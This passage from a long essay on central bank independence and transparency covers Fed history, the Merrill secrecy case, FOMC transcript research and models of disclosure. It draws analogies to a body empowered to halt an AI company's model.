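Powell is still on the board too. He stayed on as an ordinary governor, as Eccles did, and so denied Trump a vacancy to fill. In September the Fed's inspector general found no grounds for a criminal referral over the renovation, but did find that managers had failed to control its cost, which had more than doubled to $2.5 billion (Brown, 2026, *Fed watchdog clears former chair Powell in renovation probe*). Trump again called on Powell to resign. The Justice Department said it was not reopening the case, although the attorney general did not rule out acting on new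 evidence (Reuters, 2026, *DOJ will not reopen criminal probe into Fed's Powell, spokesperson says*).

The officials have outlasted the original decision. The Fed cut interest rates three times between September and December 2025, citing a weaker job market. That may have been the whole reason, but as with Volcker in 1982, the cuts alone can't show whether pressure played a part.

### Kohn's advice

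Kohn recommends that central banks stay focused on the task the law gives them, perform it well and explain it clearly. He also acknowledges their failures. He thinks a framework the Fed adopted in 2020 delayed its response to the inflation of 2021, and that the Fed stretched its mandate by justifying the framework partly on the grounds of job opportunities for disadvantaged groups. Other central banks took positions on Brexit and climate policy. Coyne's speeches about foreign capital suggest that the problem is old, because they turned a dispute about interest rates into one about whether he was overstepping his role.

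Kohn considers competence the strongest defence of independence. He concedes that central banks cannot control oil prices or government budgets, but thinks a candid account of a mistake can strengthen their credibility. The renovation shows that competence also includes managing the bank's own spending. The cost overruns had nothing to do with interest rates, but they gave Powell's opponents something to investigate. Members of a company's safety body should expect people to examine their expenses and outside interests just as closely after a costly halt.

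Kohn puts legislators first among the people a central bank has to persuade, because they can change its powers. For a guardian, the equivalent would be the people who can amend its charter, and it would need to talk to them well before it had bad news to deliver.

In the lecture Kohn, like Tucker, defends independence more readily for monetary policy than for bank regulation. He accepts that elected governments should have more influence over regulation, because it often affects some firms and sectors much more than others. This is less encouraging for a body that decides whether to halt one company's model, because the effects of that decision are just as uneven.

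### Supports that recur

| Episode | Main defenders of the bank | What the other side could use | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accord, 1951 | Allies in Congress | A new law, a new chair | The chair left, the decision lasted |
| Coyne, 1961 | The Senate | A law vacating his office | He left, and policy eased |
| Burns, 1970–72 | Hardly anyone in public | Private pressure, a larger board | Rates fell before the election |
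| Volcker, 1979–82 | Reagan, most of the time | A new law, impeachment | Inflation fell, and policy eased in 1982 |
| Cook and Powell, 2025–26 | Courts, former officials, a few senators | Removal for cause, prosecution, appointments | Both still governors in early December 2026 |

The defenders who mattered most usually had the power to block an action. A president can veto a bill, a senator can hold up a nominee, and a judge can keep an official in her job. Former Fed chairs can offer only their reputations, which probably help most when a court or legislature is already deciding the matter. Coyne had the Senate's support, but by then he had lost the support of the government and much of his own profession.

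Burns and Volcker had the same legal protection, so the statute cannot explain why one is remembered for yielding and the other for resisting. Their characters differed, and so did public opinion. By Volcker's time, after a decade of inflation, many people wanted somebody to stop it. A body that halts a dangerous model before any disaster would lack this kind of support. The same order might be much easier to defend a month after a serious accident at another company.

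Publicity helped Eccles and Powell, who both exposed pressure that would have worked better in private, but it did not save Coyne's job. A fixed override procedure such as Canada's makes publicity depend less on one official's willingness to fight, because the minister has to announce the override.

Financial markets help protect central banks from political pressure, but they may have the opposite effect on a body that can halt an AI company's model. When a government attacks its central bank, investors who fear inflation sell the government's bonds, which raises its borrowing costs almost immediately. Shareholders in an AI company might well bid up its price on news that the owners had overruled a halt and the model was going on sale.

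These lessons all come from a few famous cases, which are famous partly because of how they ended. Central bankers tell the story of Volcker because inflation fell. Coyne was also stubborn, outspoken and willing to tolerate unemployment, and if he had kept his job and proved right, people might now credit those traits for his success. The sample also leaves out most cases in which central bankers quietly gave in to pressure. Historians know so much about Nixon's pressure on Burns because Nixon recorded his own conversations.

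A decision's survival also doesn't show that it was right. Coyne's critics thought his policy was causing needless unemployment, and a better-protected governor could have continued it for longer. A fairer test would collect episodes of pressure before anyone knew how they ended, as Binder's survey of country reports partly does, and then compare the banks that resisted with those that gave in. Cook's case is still open, so anyone who thinks that courts and a visible procedure are enough to protect an official can predict the outcome now.

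## How central banks moved from secrecy to published reasons

Paul Volcker explained his unpopular policy in speeches and press conferences. Montagu Norman, who governed the Bank of England from 1920 to 1944, avoided explaining anything if he could. "Never explain, never excuse" became known as his motto, and he sometimes travelled as "Professor Skinner" to escape reporters. Around 1930 his deputy, Ernest Harvey, appeared before the Macmillan Committee, a government inquiry into finance. When John Maynard Keynes asked him whether the Bank ever gave reasons for its policy, Harvey replied, "It is a dangerous thing to start to give reasons."

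Harvey thought that if a bank defended itself, people would think it needed defending. Secrecy was also easier to justify while Britain was on the gold standard, because anyone could check whether the Bank still exchanged its notes for gold at the fixed price. Britain left the gold standard in 1931, but the secrecy continued. Goodfriend (1986), in *Monetary Mystique*, quotes the economist Karl Brunner, who thought the mystique around central banks protected them from political criticism. People who believed that only insiders could understand central banking had little choice but to trust those insiders.

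### The Fed's case for secrecy

In March 1975 a law student, David Merrill, used the Freedom of Information Act to request the records of the Fed's January and February policy meetings. The act requires federal agencies to justify anything they withhold. The most important document was the directive, which set the Fed trading desk's targets for money supply growth and the overnight interest rate. The Fed published each directive about 90 days after the meeting. In April it cut the delay to 45 days but refused to publish immediately, and Merrill sued.

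He won in the district court in 1976 and again on appeal. Meanwhile the Fed shortened the delay once more, publishing each directive just after the next meeting had replaced it. In the same month it stopped keeping the detailed minutes it had kept since 1936, which left fewer records for anyone to request.

The Supreme Court set aside Merrill's victory in *Federal Open Market Committee of Federal Reserve System v. Merrill* (1979). It held that the Fed could delay publication slightly if immediate release would significantly harm the government's monetary functions or commercial interests. The district court then had to decide whether immediate release would cause such harm. Merrill offered six experts, including Milton Friedman, who thought prompt publication would improve policy. Both sides agreed that nobody could know the precise effect of prompt publication, because the Fed had never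 tried it.

The district court ruled for the Fed in *Merrill v. Federal Open Market Committee* (1981). The judge wrote that the Fed "has concluded that uncertainty in the monetary markets best serves its needs", and that a court lacked the expertise to overrule it on economic theory. He also accepted that publication would make the Fed's trading less profitable, a point Merrill had not disproved.

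The case made the Fed set out a detailed defence of secrecy for the first time. Goodfriend, who worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, answered it point by point.

The Fed said large traders would profit unfairly if it released directives immediately, because they could interpret them fastest. Goodfriend replied that firms were already paying specialists to guess what the Fed was doing, and that publishing the directive would make the same information cheap for everyone. The Fed also feared that traders would misread the directive's vague wording. Goodfriend suggested writing it more clearly, since traders would otherwise react to speeches and money-supply figures, which were even easier to misread.

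The Fed's staff estimated that publication could add $300 million a year to the cost of government borrowing, by making interest rates more volatile and government bonds riskier to hold. Goodfriend thought secrecy was more likely to raise the cost. Under secrecy, traders would guess the Fed's intentions correctly on average, but they would make larger errors than if they knew the Fed's intentions. He conceded that secrecy might make some of the Fed's very short-term trading cheaper.

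Volcker told a congressman in 1984 that markets would treat a published directive as a promise, even though the Fed's actions depended on events it could not foresee. Goodfriend answered that investors routinely trade contracts whose payoffs depend on future events, so they could understand a conditional plan. The Fed also wanted to smooth interest rates, and he pointed out that it could do so openly by fixing the overnight rate until the next meeting, which is close to what it does now.

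Goodfriend suspected that politics partly explained the Fed's secrecy. Publication would make it easier to compare the Fed's results with its intentions, which would intensify the debate about policy. He accepted that secrecy might protect the Fed from short-term political pressure, but noted that secrecy also makes this protection impossible to verify. Secrecy did not protect Arthur Burns, because Nixon pressured him in private.

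In *Monetary Mystique and the Fed's Path Toward Increased Transparency*, Lars Svensson, a Swedish economist and former central banker, calls Goodfriend's critique "devastating" but adds that the Fed still took many years to change.

### A model in which ambiguity pays

Alex Cukierman and Allan Meltzer asked why a central bank might choose to be unclear even if it could be precise. Their model, which Goodfriend reviews in its 1985 version, builds on Barro and Gordon's, in which the bank gains from surprise inflation. They assume that the value the bank places on a surprise shifts over time, that these shifts tend to last, and that the public cannot observe them. People see only how fast the money supply grows, which depends on both the bank's target and accidental errors. The bank cannot bind itself to a target, but it can choose how precisely to control the money supply.

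Suppose political opinion shifts and the bank raises its target by 4 percentage points. If its control is exact, people recognise the change immediately and expect more inflation, so the bank can surprise them only once. If its control is loose, they attribute part of the increase to accident. If accidents and target changes have varied equally in the past, their best guess is that the target rose by only 2 points. Their expectations then catch up slowly, so the bank can keep surprising them for longer.

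Loose control also makes inflation more erratic, which the bank dislikes. Cukierman and Meltzer found that a bank will accept the erratic inflation if it cares enough about the present compared with the future.

This explains why secrecy might suit a central bank, but it is a weak argument that secrecy serves the public. As Goodfriend observed, a bank that shares society's known aims has no hidden preferences to protect. Secrecy is harder to defend if the bank's aims differ from society's.

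Goodfriend drew a practical lesson from another model, by Matthew Canzoneri, in which the bank has private data about the demand for money and can exaggerate the figures to excuse an inflationary policy. He suggested that a separate agency could collect the data and give it to the bank and the public at the same time. The same reasoning applies to a company whose managers test an AI model they also want to release.

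### Reasons as the price of independence

New Zealand had double-digit inflation for much of the 1970s and 1980s, under a law that let the finance minister direct the central bank. A 1989 law gave the bank control of monetary policy and made price stability its main aim. The minister and the governor had to sign and publish an agreement on the target, the contract that Walsh later analysed. The government could impose a different aim, but only temporarily and by a public order.

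The law also required the bank to publish a statement at least every six months explaining how it would meet the target and reviewing its past decisions. Inflation might miss the target because the governor had made a mistake or because oil prices had jumped. A minister needed to know which before deciding whether to dismiss the governor, and voters needed to know in order to judge the minister.

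After the pound fell out of the European exchange-rate system in September 1992, the British government adopted an inflation target and asked the Bank of England to report on progress. The Bank published its first *Inflation Report* in February 1993, four years before it gained control of interest rates. The chancellor still set rates, but people would now notice if he ignored the Bank's analysis.

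In 1994 the Treasury also began publishing minutes of the chancellor's monthly meetings with the governor. In May 1995 the chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, rejected the governor's advice to raise rates, and the public could read about it some weeks later. Later events tended to support Clarke's decision, but publication had made it politically harder to overrule the Bank. Publishing advice can thus give an adviser some influence even without a veto.

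When the government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1997, it demanded more disclosure in return. A nine-member committee would set rates and publish minutes showing how each member voted. If inflation missed the target by more than one percentage point in either direction, the governor had to write an open letter to the chancellor explaining why, what the committee would do and how long it would take. Mervyn King wrote the first in April 2007, when inflation had reached 3.1% against a target of 2%.

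Wilkins describes independence as operational freedom "paired with hard accountability". Politicians who give up control of interest rates still have to answer for that decision, and they need evidence of how the bank uses its power. But disclosure creates accountability only if someone can act on it. British inflation passed 11% in 2022 and Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, wrote a series of open letters, but he kept his job. The letters usefully gave Parliament and the press something specific to challenge, but they were a much weaker form of accountability than New Zealand's threat of dismissal.

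### The Fed and the ECB open up

Under pressure from Congress, the Fed began publishing its meeting minutes, as well as full transcripts after a five-year delay (Rugaber, 2026, *Warsh's gamble*). Henry González, who had once threatened to impeach Volcker, led the campaign for transcripts in 1993. Their publication later changed how Fed officials spoke in meetings.

On February 4, 1994, the Fed issued its first statement announcing a decision on interest rates. Until then, traders had usually worked out a change by watching the Fed buy and sell securities. The Fed said it issued the statement to avoid any misunderstanding of its purposes. The statement announced the first rate increase in five years, and the Dow Jones share index fell 2.4% that day, according to ABC News' *A quieter Federal Reserve could mean volatile markets, higher rates* (2026).

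Many of the later steps toward openness came from a different argument, that central banks could make their decisions more effective by explaining them. The overnight rate has little direct effect on most borrowers, since the cost of a mortgage or business loan depends on where lenders expect that rate to go over several years. Explaining a decision can influence those expectations, so central bankers had their own reason to do it, beyond what legislators demanded.

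In 2005 the Fed began releasing its minutes sooner, three weeks after each meeting. After it cut its overnight rate almost to zero in December 2008, it had little room to cut further, so it relied more on forward guidance, meaning statements about its likely future decisions. In 2011 Ben Bernanke began holding press conferences after every other meeting, and Jerome Powell later held them after every one. In January 2012 the Fed adopted an explicit 2% inflation goal and began publishing policymakers' anonymous interest-rate projections, known as the "dot plot". The Fed chose the 2% figure itself, whereas in Britain the government sets the target.

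The European Central Bank held press conferences from the start but was slower to publish accounts of its discussions. Its critics thought it owed the public more, because its independence rests on a treaty that member states can change only unanimously. Otmar Issing, then its chief economist, argued in 1999 that publishing individual votes would expose the national central bank governors on its council to pressure at home. Since 2015 the ECB has published accounts about four weeks after its policy meetings, without saying who argued what. Keeping members' votes and arguments private may protect their independence, but outsiders cannot check whether they vote for the euro area or for their own countries.

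### The worldwide trend

Dincer, Eichengreen and Geraats (2022), in *Trends in Monetary Policy Transparency Around the World*, measured disclosure at 112 central banks from 1998 to 2019. Their index has 15 components, each scored 0, ½ or 1, covering a bank's objectives, the economic information it uses, how it makes decisions, how it announces and explains them, and how it evaluates the results. A vote record counts as much as a numerical target, so the total measures the range of information a bank publishes, not the quality of that information.

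The average transparency score rose throughout the period, in countries at every level of national income. The share of banks that published numerical economic forecasts rose from less than 10% in 1998 to more than 60% in 2019, and the share that explained changes in policy rose from just over 10% to nearly 60%. Banks with inflation targets remained the most open. NBER's *Central Bank Policies Are More Transparent* (2009) reported that, on an earlier version of the index covering 100 countries, no country became less transparent between 1998 and 2006.

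Transparency has grown more slowly since then. Between 2015 and 2019, 41 banks became more transparent and six became less so, mostly because they published documents later or less often. *Central Bank Transparency*, an Australian National University paper, did not establish whether an earlier slowdown reflected natural limits or "fatigue".

Dincer and colleagues argue that transparency gives independent central banks legitimacy by making it possible to hold them accountable. The index shows that disclosure spread, but it cannot show whether people trusted the banks more as a result.

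### When public statements carry too much weight

Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin made the best-known theoretical case for limits in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). In their model, each person wants to guess the state of the economy correctly but also wants to match other people's guesses, as an investor does when a share's price depends on what others will pay. Each person has a private estimate and hears the same public announcement. Let α be the precision of the announcement, which is one divided by the variance of its error, and let β be the precision of each private estimate. If people give a weight of r to matching each other, the weight they put on the announcement is

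α / (α + β(1 − r)).

When r is zero, people weigh the announcement by its accuracy alone. When r is higher, they rely on it more because they know everybody else has heard it too.

Suppose r is 0.75, private estimates have an error variance of 1, and the announcement has an error variance of 10. People would guess most accurately by giving the announcement a weight of 9%, but they give it 29%. The average squared error of their guesses is 1.33, compared with 1 without the announcement, because they all rely too much on the same poor signal and too little on their own estimates.

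Svensson replied in 2006 that the same model usually favours openness. If the announcement in the example were as accurate as the private estimates, people would still rely on it too much, giving it a weight of 80% instead of 50%, but their average squared error would fall to 0.68. A slight improvement in an announcement's accuracy can do harm only if its error variance is more than eight times that of the private estimates. An announcement at least as accurate as those estimates is always better than none. Svensson considered the harmful case unlikely because central banks employ large forecasting staffs.

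The reply is convincing for information about the economy. Forward guidance adds another problem, because people may treat a forecast of the bank's own behaviour as a commitment. In May 2013 Bernanke told Congress that the Fed might slow its bond purchases, then $85 billion a month, at one of its next few meetings. Investors took this as a sign that interest rates would rise too. The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from about 2% to about 3% by September, and currencies such as India's and Brazil's fell sharply. The Fed did not slow its purchases until after its December meeting. This "taper tantrum" was much like the reaction Volcker had feared in 1984.

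In 2021 the Fed's guidance delayed its response to inflation. The Fed had promised to keep its overnight rate near zero until employment had fully recovered and inflation had reached 2% and was on track to exceed it for some time. In March 2021 most policymakers projected no increase before 2024. Consumer price inflation reached 7% in December, but the Fed waited until March 2022 to raise rates. Most forecasters had also misjudged inflation, so guidance was only part of the reason for the delay. Mahedy (2026), in *Way Too Early Takes on the October FOMC Meeting*, thinks published forecasts had left policymakers "cornered".

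In Australia, the same kind of guidance damaged trust in the central bank. Its governor, Philip Lowe, said repeatedly that he did not expect to raise rates until 2024. He attached conditions to this forecast, but many borrowers remembered only the date. The bank started raising rates in May 2022, and later that year Lowe apologised to people who had borrowed because of what he had said.

The Bank of England asked Bernanke, now one of Anthropic's trustees, to review its forecasting after it failed to foresee the surge in inflation. His 2024 report found that the Bank's forecasts had worsened about as much as those of other central banks, and that some of its software was seriously out of date. He recommended that the Bank put less emphasis on a single central forecast and drop its "fan charts", which showed uncertainty as widening coloured bands. He proposed that it instead publish alternative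 scenarios to show how it might respond if, say, energy prices rose. He left open whether committee members should publish their own interest-rate forecasts.

A body can use scenarios to show people how it would react to events without having to predict them. An AI safety committee, for example, could publish which test results would lead it to halt a model.

### The Fed cuts back in 2026

Kevin Warsh, who became the Fed's chair in May 2026, thinks that markets have come to depend too much on its guidance. At his first meeting, in June, the Fed cut its statement from 341 words in April to 132 and removed hints about its next moves. Saphir (2026) reports in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review* that Warsh also declined to submit an interest-rate projection, so the dot plot showed rate forecasts from only 18 of the 19 policymakers. Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed’s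 forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, agrees with Warsh that the dots are probably more trouble than they are worth.

In October the Fed chair announced that the Fed would vote on interest rates less often. It has scheduled eight decisions for 2026, seven for 2027 and six for 2028, according to Gerlach (2026) in *Fewer Fed Meetings, More Consequential Decisions?*. The committee will still meet eight times a year and will use the other meetings to discuss strategy. The first strategy meeting, in October 2027, will produce no policy statement, according to Liu and Xu (2026) in *美联储主席宣布将减少议息频次*, a report by China's Xinhua news agency.

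Policymakers largely support the new calendar, which gives them more data before each vote. But Gerlach expects that fewer decisions will lead to larger rate changes and draw more attention to officials' speeches, whereas Warsh wants less signalling. William English, a former senior Fed official, objects to reducing both decisions and signalling at once. "The longer the gap, the more communication does matter," he said, as quoted in Raw Story's *Silence by Trump’s Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026).

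The harm so far is hard to measure. The S&P 500 share index fell 1.2% on the day of Warsh's first press conference, but investors were also learning his views on the economy that day. George Pearkes, a market strategist, told Rugaber of the Associated Press that less guidance might raise mortgage rates by about a quarter of a percentage point.

The Fed has cut back most on what it says about the future, and has kept most of its record of past decisions. *Warsh Sets Up Five Task Forces* (Cortright, 2026) reported that Warsh would not commit in June to keeping press conferences. He still held one in October, where he restated the 2% goal and explained why the committee had left rates unchanged. The Federal Reserve's *December 2026* calendar lists another for December 9, with minutes due on December 30. A task force is reviewing the Fed's communications, so more cuts may follow.

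In a 2014 review for the Bank of England, Warsh had also sought to keep some discussion private. He recommended that the Bank publish transcripts of its decision meetings after eight years but leave members' earlier deliberations unpublished, so that they could think aloud. The Bank adopted this plan. The table compares its current practice with that of the Fed and the ECB.

| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England | European Central Bank |
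|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Same day, with a press conference | Same day, with a press conference once a quarter | Same day, with a press conference |
| Individual votes | By name, in the minutes at the latest | By name, same day | Unpublished |
| Account of the discussion | About three weeks later | Same day | About four weeks later |
| Fullest record | Transcripts after about five years | Transcripts of decision meetings after eight years | Confidential records after 30 years |
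| What stays private | Who made which rate projection, for years | Deliberations before the decision meeting | Who argued what, for decades |

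## What market data and meeting transcripts show about communication

Central banks became more open partly because they expected their decisions to work better if they explained them. Researchers can test this with two unusually detailed records, market prices and the Fed's meeting transcripts. Traders bet on future interest rates all day, so prices show within minutes how an announcement changed their expectations. The transcripts contain nearly every word policymakers said in their meetings, including in years when they thought nobody would ever read them.

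### Prices in the half hour around an announcement

Economists often use an event study to measure the effect of an announcement. They compare a price just before the announcement with the same price shortly afterwards, and attribute the change to the announcement because little else is likely to have happened in between. For interest rates, they can use the price of a federal funds futures contract, which pays out according to the average overnight rate in a given month. Suppose the contract for next June implies a rate of 4.00% ten minutes before a Fed statement and 3.90% twenty minutes after it. Unless traders' attitude to risk also changed, the statement lowered the rate they expect in June by 0.10 percentage points.

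The method detects only surprises. If everyone expects the Fed to cut rates and it does, the price hardly moves, even though the cut may matter a lot to borrowers.

Gürkaynak, Sack and Swanson (2005), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, used this method to separate the effects of the Fed's decisions from those of its words. They used prices from within each trading day back to 1990 to measure how announcements changed the rates traders expected over the following year. The surprise in the current rate did not fully explain these changes, so more than the decision mattered. They needed a second factor, which they defined to have no effect on the current rate and to capture only changes in its expected path. This path factor was closely associated with the Fed's statements.

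On January 28, 2004, the Fed left its rate at 1%, as traders expected. But it dropped a phrase about keeping rates low for "a considerable period" and said instead that it could be "patient" about raising them. Within half an hour, yields on two-year government bonds rose about 0.20 percentage points and those on five-year bonds about 0.25.

Over the whole period, the path factor accounted for more than three-quarters of the movement in five- and ten-year yields that the two factors explained. So the Fed's words affected long-term borrowing costs on those days much more than its immediate decisions did. But the words presumably worked because traders expected the Fed to act on them. A body that had never carried out a warning could not rely on the same response. We also can't tell from the prices whether traders were learning about the Fed's intentions or about its view of the economy, since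 a gloomy statement lowers expected rates either way.

*Central Bank Communication and Monetary Policy* (Blinder, Ehrmann and colleagues, 2008), a survey of the wider literature, concluded that communication can move markets and make interest-rate decisions easier to predict. Official statements, reports and minutes had the clearest effects, according to VoxEU's *Central bank communication*. The survey found no consensus on the best communication strategy, and central banks' practices varied widely. The Fed's guidance in 2021 showed that predictable decisions can also be bad.

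### Disagreeing in public

In December 2025 the Fed voted nine to three to cut its main rate. Two of the dissenters wanted no cut and the third wanted a larger one. Investors could learn from the dissents that the committee might move in either direction next.

Metals Mine's *Why Fed Officials Rarely Vote Against the Chair* describes research in which Fed officials who voted against the consensus were less likely to influence later decisions. Their colleagues may have been punishing them for dissenting, but officials with unusual views might have had little influence anyway.

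Most members have limited influence even when they don't dissent. UT Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) reports that the chair's preferred rate change passes almost one-for-one into the final decision, while other members' preferences have only a weak effect. Discussion still affects how the committee assesses risks and explains its policy, but investors have good reason to give the chair's speeches much more weight than anyone else's.

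The other 18 policymakers still give speeches. A policymaker who is losing the argument inside the committee can try to change what investors expect, because the committee may be reluctant to disappoint them. Colleagues then have a reason to respond with their own speeches, and the public hears conflicting signals. Event studies probably underestimate this contest, since they need a public announcement to time and officials can also talk privately to journalists and newsletter writers. The subtitle of *One Fed, Many Voices*, a 2025 Chicago Fed working paper, presents the choice as coordinated communication or transparent debate.

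Publishing a split vote has an additional danger for a guardian. If trustees announced that they had blocked a model by three votes to two, the owners would know that persuading or replacing one trustee could reverse the decision. The European Central Bank keeps its members' votes private for a similar reason.

### What a president's tweets did to expected rates

Event studies can also detect doubts about a central bank's independence. During his first term, Donald Trump repeatedly criticised the Fed on Twitter and demanded lower rates. *Threats to central bank independence* (Bianchi, Gómez-Cram and colleagues, 2023) compares prices just before and just after each tweet. On average, traders' expected interest rate fell after a tweet, with larger falls for more distant months.

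An earlier version of the study (Bianchi, Kind and Kung, 2020) estimated the cumulative effect at about 0.10 percentage points on average and 0.185 points at the longest horizon. The Fed usually changes its rate by 0.25 points at a time, so all the tweets together moved expectations by less than one typical change. Expectations still moved, even though the president had no legal power to tell the Fed what to do.

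A tweet might also have contained news, for instance about tariffs, that would lead even a fully independent Fed to cut rates. Measuring market moves over a short window does not rule this out, because the news and the criticism arrive together. But share prices rose after the tweets, whereas bad news about the economy would normally lower them. This makes it more likely that traders expected the Fed to give in to the criticism, at least a little.

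Such doubts can weaken a central bank further. Thilo Kind, one of the researchers, told The Duke Chronicle (*Are Trump's tweets threatening the independence of Federal Reserve?*, 2019) that the Fed pays close attention to what markets expect. Once traders count on a cut, refusing it is an unpleasant surprise. The 2023 version of the study used a separate statistical model to estimate longer-run effects and found that the tweets had an important effect on policy itself. This evidence is weaker than the price evidence because many other things influence interest rates over several months.

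Long-term government bond yields fell after the tweets but rose in April 2025, when Trump seemed ready to fire Jerome Powell. Traders may have taken the tweets as a sign of slightly lower rates and the threat of dismissal as a sign of higher inflation later. The comparison is rough because investors were also worried about tariffs in 2025.

All these prices measure credibility but are poor evidence of perceived legitimacy. A trader who considers the Fed illegitimate will still bet on its next decision. People who don't trade have no direct effect on the price, however much the decision hurts them.

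Even the credibility of a mission guardian would be hard to measure in this way. Gürkaynak and his colleagues had more than a hundred announcements to compare, while a guardian that halts one model in a decade would provide only one. If the company is publicly traded, researchers could at least watch its share price after a halt. But a small fall might mean that investors thought the model was unimportant or expected somebody to overrule the halt.

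### The transcripts that Fed officials thought did not exist

From the mid-1970s, the Fed's staff taped policy meetings to help them write the minutes. Committee members believed the staff then erased the tapes. The staff did record over them, but kept typed transcripts. Most members learned this only in October 1993, while Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new ones. Alan Greenspan, then the chair, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

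The discovery surprised most members, so it created a natural experiment. Researchers can compare what officials said when they thought their words were private with what the same people said once they expected publication.

The transcripts show more disagreement than the official votes did. In *The FOMC*, Meade (2005) found that members voted against the final decision 7.5% of the time but voiced disagreement with Greenspan's interest-rate proposal in roughly 30% of cases. She later revised the second figure down, though her conclusions stood. The US Supreme Court showed a similar pattern in the late 1800s, when justices dissented in 40% of private conference votes but only 9% of published decisions.

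Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used these data to test the effect of publication. Greenspan usually proposed a rate before asking the other members for their views. In meetings from 1989 to 1997, members were less likely to disagree with him aloud once they knew the public would eventually read the transcripts. The result held after the researchers controlled for the state of the economy and the Fed's own forecasts. In a column for VoxEU, they added that interruptions and off-the-cuff remarks had given way to prepared statements.

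Naked Capitalism's *Did FOMC Transparency Lead to Overly Low Interest Rates?* (2008) went further than the study, concluding that the quieter debate had let Greenspan keep interest rates too low. The study measured what people said, so it cannot establish that. The Fed also raised its main rate from 3% to 6% between February 1994 and February 1995, just after the change.

However, a simple comparison of the years before and after 1993 can't isolate the effect of publication, because the economy was recovering and new members with academic backgrounds were joining the committee, and either could have changed the discussion. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, tried to isolate it. They reasoned that newcomers should respond most to publication, because outsiders have not yet formed an opinion of their ability. So they compared how newcomers and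 veterans changed in the same meetings. A recession that affected both groups equally would not change the difference between them.

They studied 19 members who were serving in late 1993 and analysed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members described the economic outlook, which they could prepare for weeks in advance. In the second, they responded to Greenspan's proposal. The table gives the changes after October 1993 as a percentage of the earlier average. The last column gives the additional change for a newcomer compared with a colleague who had 20 more years at the Fed.

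| Part of the meeting | What the researchers counted | Change for all members | Additional change for newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic outlook | Numbers mentioned | +53% | +48% |
| Interest-rate decision | Numbers mentioned | +45% | +78% |
| Interest-rate decision | Separate statements | −16% | −34% |
| Interest-rate decision | Questions asked | −29% | −52% |

Hansen and colleagues also used a program that sorts words into topics by which ones tend to occur together, then estimates how much of each speech belongs to each topic. When discussing the outlook, newcomers began to cover a wider range of topics than veterans did, which may mean they had prepared more. When discussing the decision, they covered a narrower range and became about 3.5% more likely to raise no objection. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, had described the motive years earlier, saying that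 a young, career-minded president with a family to feed tends to oppose the governors more gently.

The finding about objections is less secure than the others. It relies on a computer's estimate of dissent, based on the topics members discussed. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade and Stasavage's hand-coded measure instead, the difference between newcomers and veterans was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. The broader pattern is more convincing, because they found almost none of the same effects when they reran the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990.

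Newcomers therefore seem to have prepared more and challenged less. To judge which mattered more, Hansen and colleagues adapted the method Google used to rank web pages, in which a page is important if important pages link to it. In their version, a member was influential if influential colleagues later took up the same topics. Newcomers became more influential after 1993. Their influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose by 1.6% to 12.4% relative to veterans, depending on how topic similarity was measured. The researchers concluded that the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity.

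That is reasonable evidence that newcomers' contributions became more useful, but it does not show that the Fed made better decisions. A newcomer who learned to raise the topics Greenspan was already likely to discuss would also appear influential. Real arguments may also have moved out of the meetings. Greenspan used to visit the other governors in their offices beforehand to explain which way he was leaning, and no transcript covers those conversations. The results were stronger when the researchers studied only the regional presidents, not the governors, so the visits probably did not produce them, but that does not show how much candid debate took place in private.

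Kevin Warsh considered this research in his 2014 review, *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee*, but doubted that inexperience would matter after a member's first six months. Hansen and colleagues responded by dropping each member's earliest meetings, which weakened their results somewhat but left most of them intact. Meade has told the journalist Kathleen Hays that the concern for candour behind Warsh's advice to the Bank may also influence his plans for the Fed.

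### Watching the choice or watching the result

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, argues that being watched can lead able people to hide what they think, depending on what outsiders can see. Showing outsiders the results of an expert's decisions encourages her to decide well, but showing them the decisions themselves can encourage her to do whatever a capable expert would be expected to do, even when her own information points the other way.

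His main example is a fund manager who must choose between foreign and domestic shares. Each is equally likely to do better, and half of all managers are skilled. A skilled manager always recognises when foreign shares will do better, but has no useful information when domestic shares will. An unskilled manager never has useful information. Managers don't know whether they are skilled.

Suppose investors see only whether the fund did well. A manager then improves her reputation by being right, so she follows her information and is right 5/8 of the time on average. Now suppose investors also see which shares she bought. Skilled managers receive information favouring foreign shares more often than unskilled ones do. If a manager buys foreign shares, investors who expect her to follow her information will put the chance that she is skilled at 2/3 if she is right and 1/2 if she is wrong. If she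 buys domestic shares, they will put it at 1/2 if she is right and zero if she is wrong. Every manager therefore wants to buy foreign shares, whatever her information suggests. Managers are then right only half the time, and investors learn nothing about who is skilled.

Disclosure does not always have this effect. If one choice is only slightly better evidence of skill than the other, a manager will still follow her information, and investors gain by seeing what she did. Prat also finds that revealing decisions is safer when people can observe their results, which supports delaying publication. Sweden, for example, releases the working papers behind a public decision only after the government has carried it out. The Fed's five-year delay also gives people time to see how the economy responded, but it evidently did not remove the temptation to conform.

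In the model in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, committee members pool what they know and vote accordingly if their discussion stays private, even if the public sees their votes. If the public also sees the discussion, changing one's mind looks like a sign of low ability, so less able members stick to their first opinion even when they think it is wrong. A safety committee could avoid this by publishing its votes and final reasons but not its members' early arguments, although it would still have to consider whether revealing a split vote would help its opponents.

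Prat's problem is especially difficult for a committee that halts an AI model, because outsiders see the halt but never learn what the model would have done. Members may vote for a halt to look serious if respected experts are expected to be cautious, or approve a model they privately fear if their colleagues admire people who get products released.

Judging members by results can also lead to worse decisions when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other, as Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency*. Suppose a committee thinks a model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. A member who mainly wants to be proved right should approve it, because nine times out of ten there will be no disaster. But if the disaster would do more than nine times as much damage as an unnecessary halt, approving the model is the wrong decision. To reward the right decision, outsiders would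 have to judge her by the evidence and reasons she had at the time, which they can do only if the committee publishes them.

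## Randomised experiments on explaining decisions to the public

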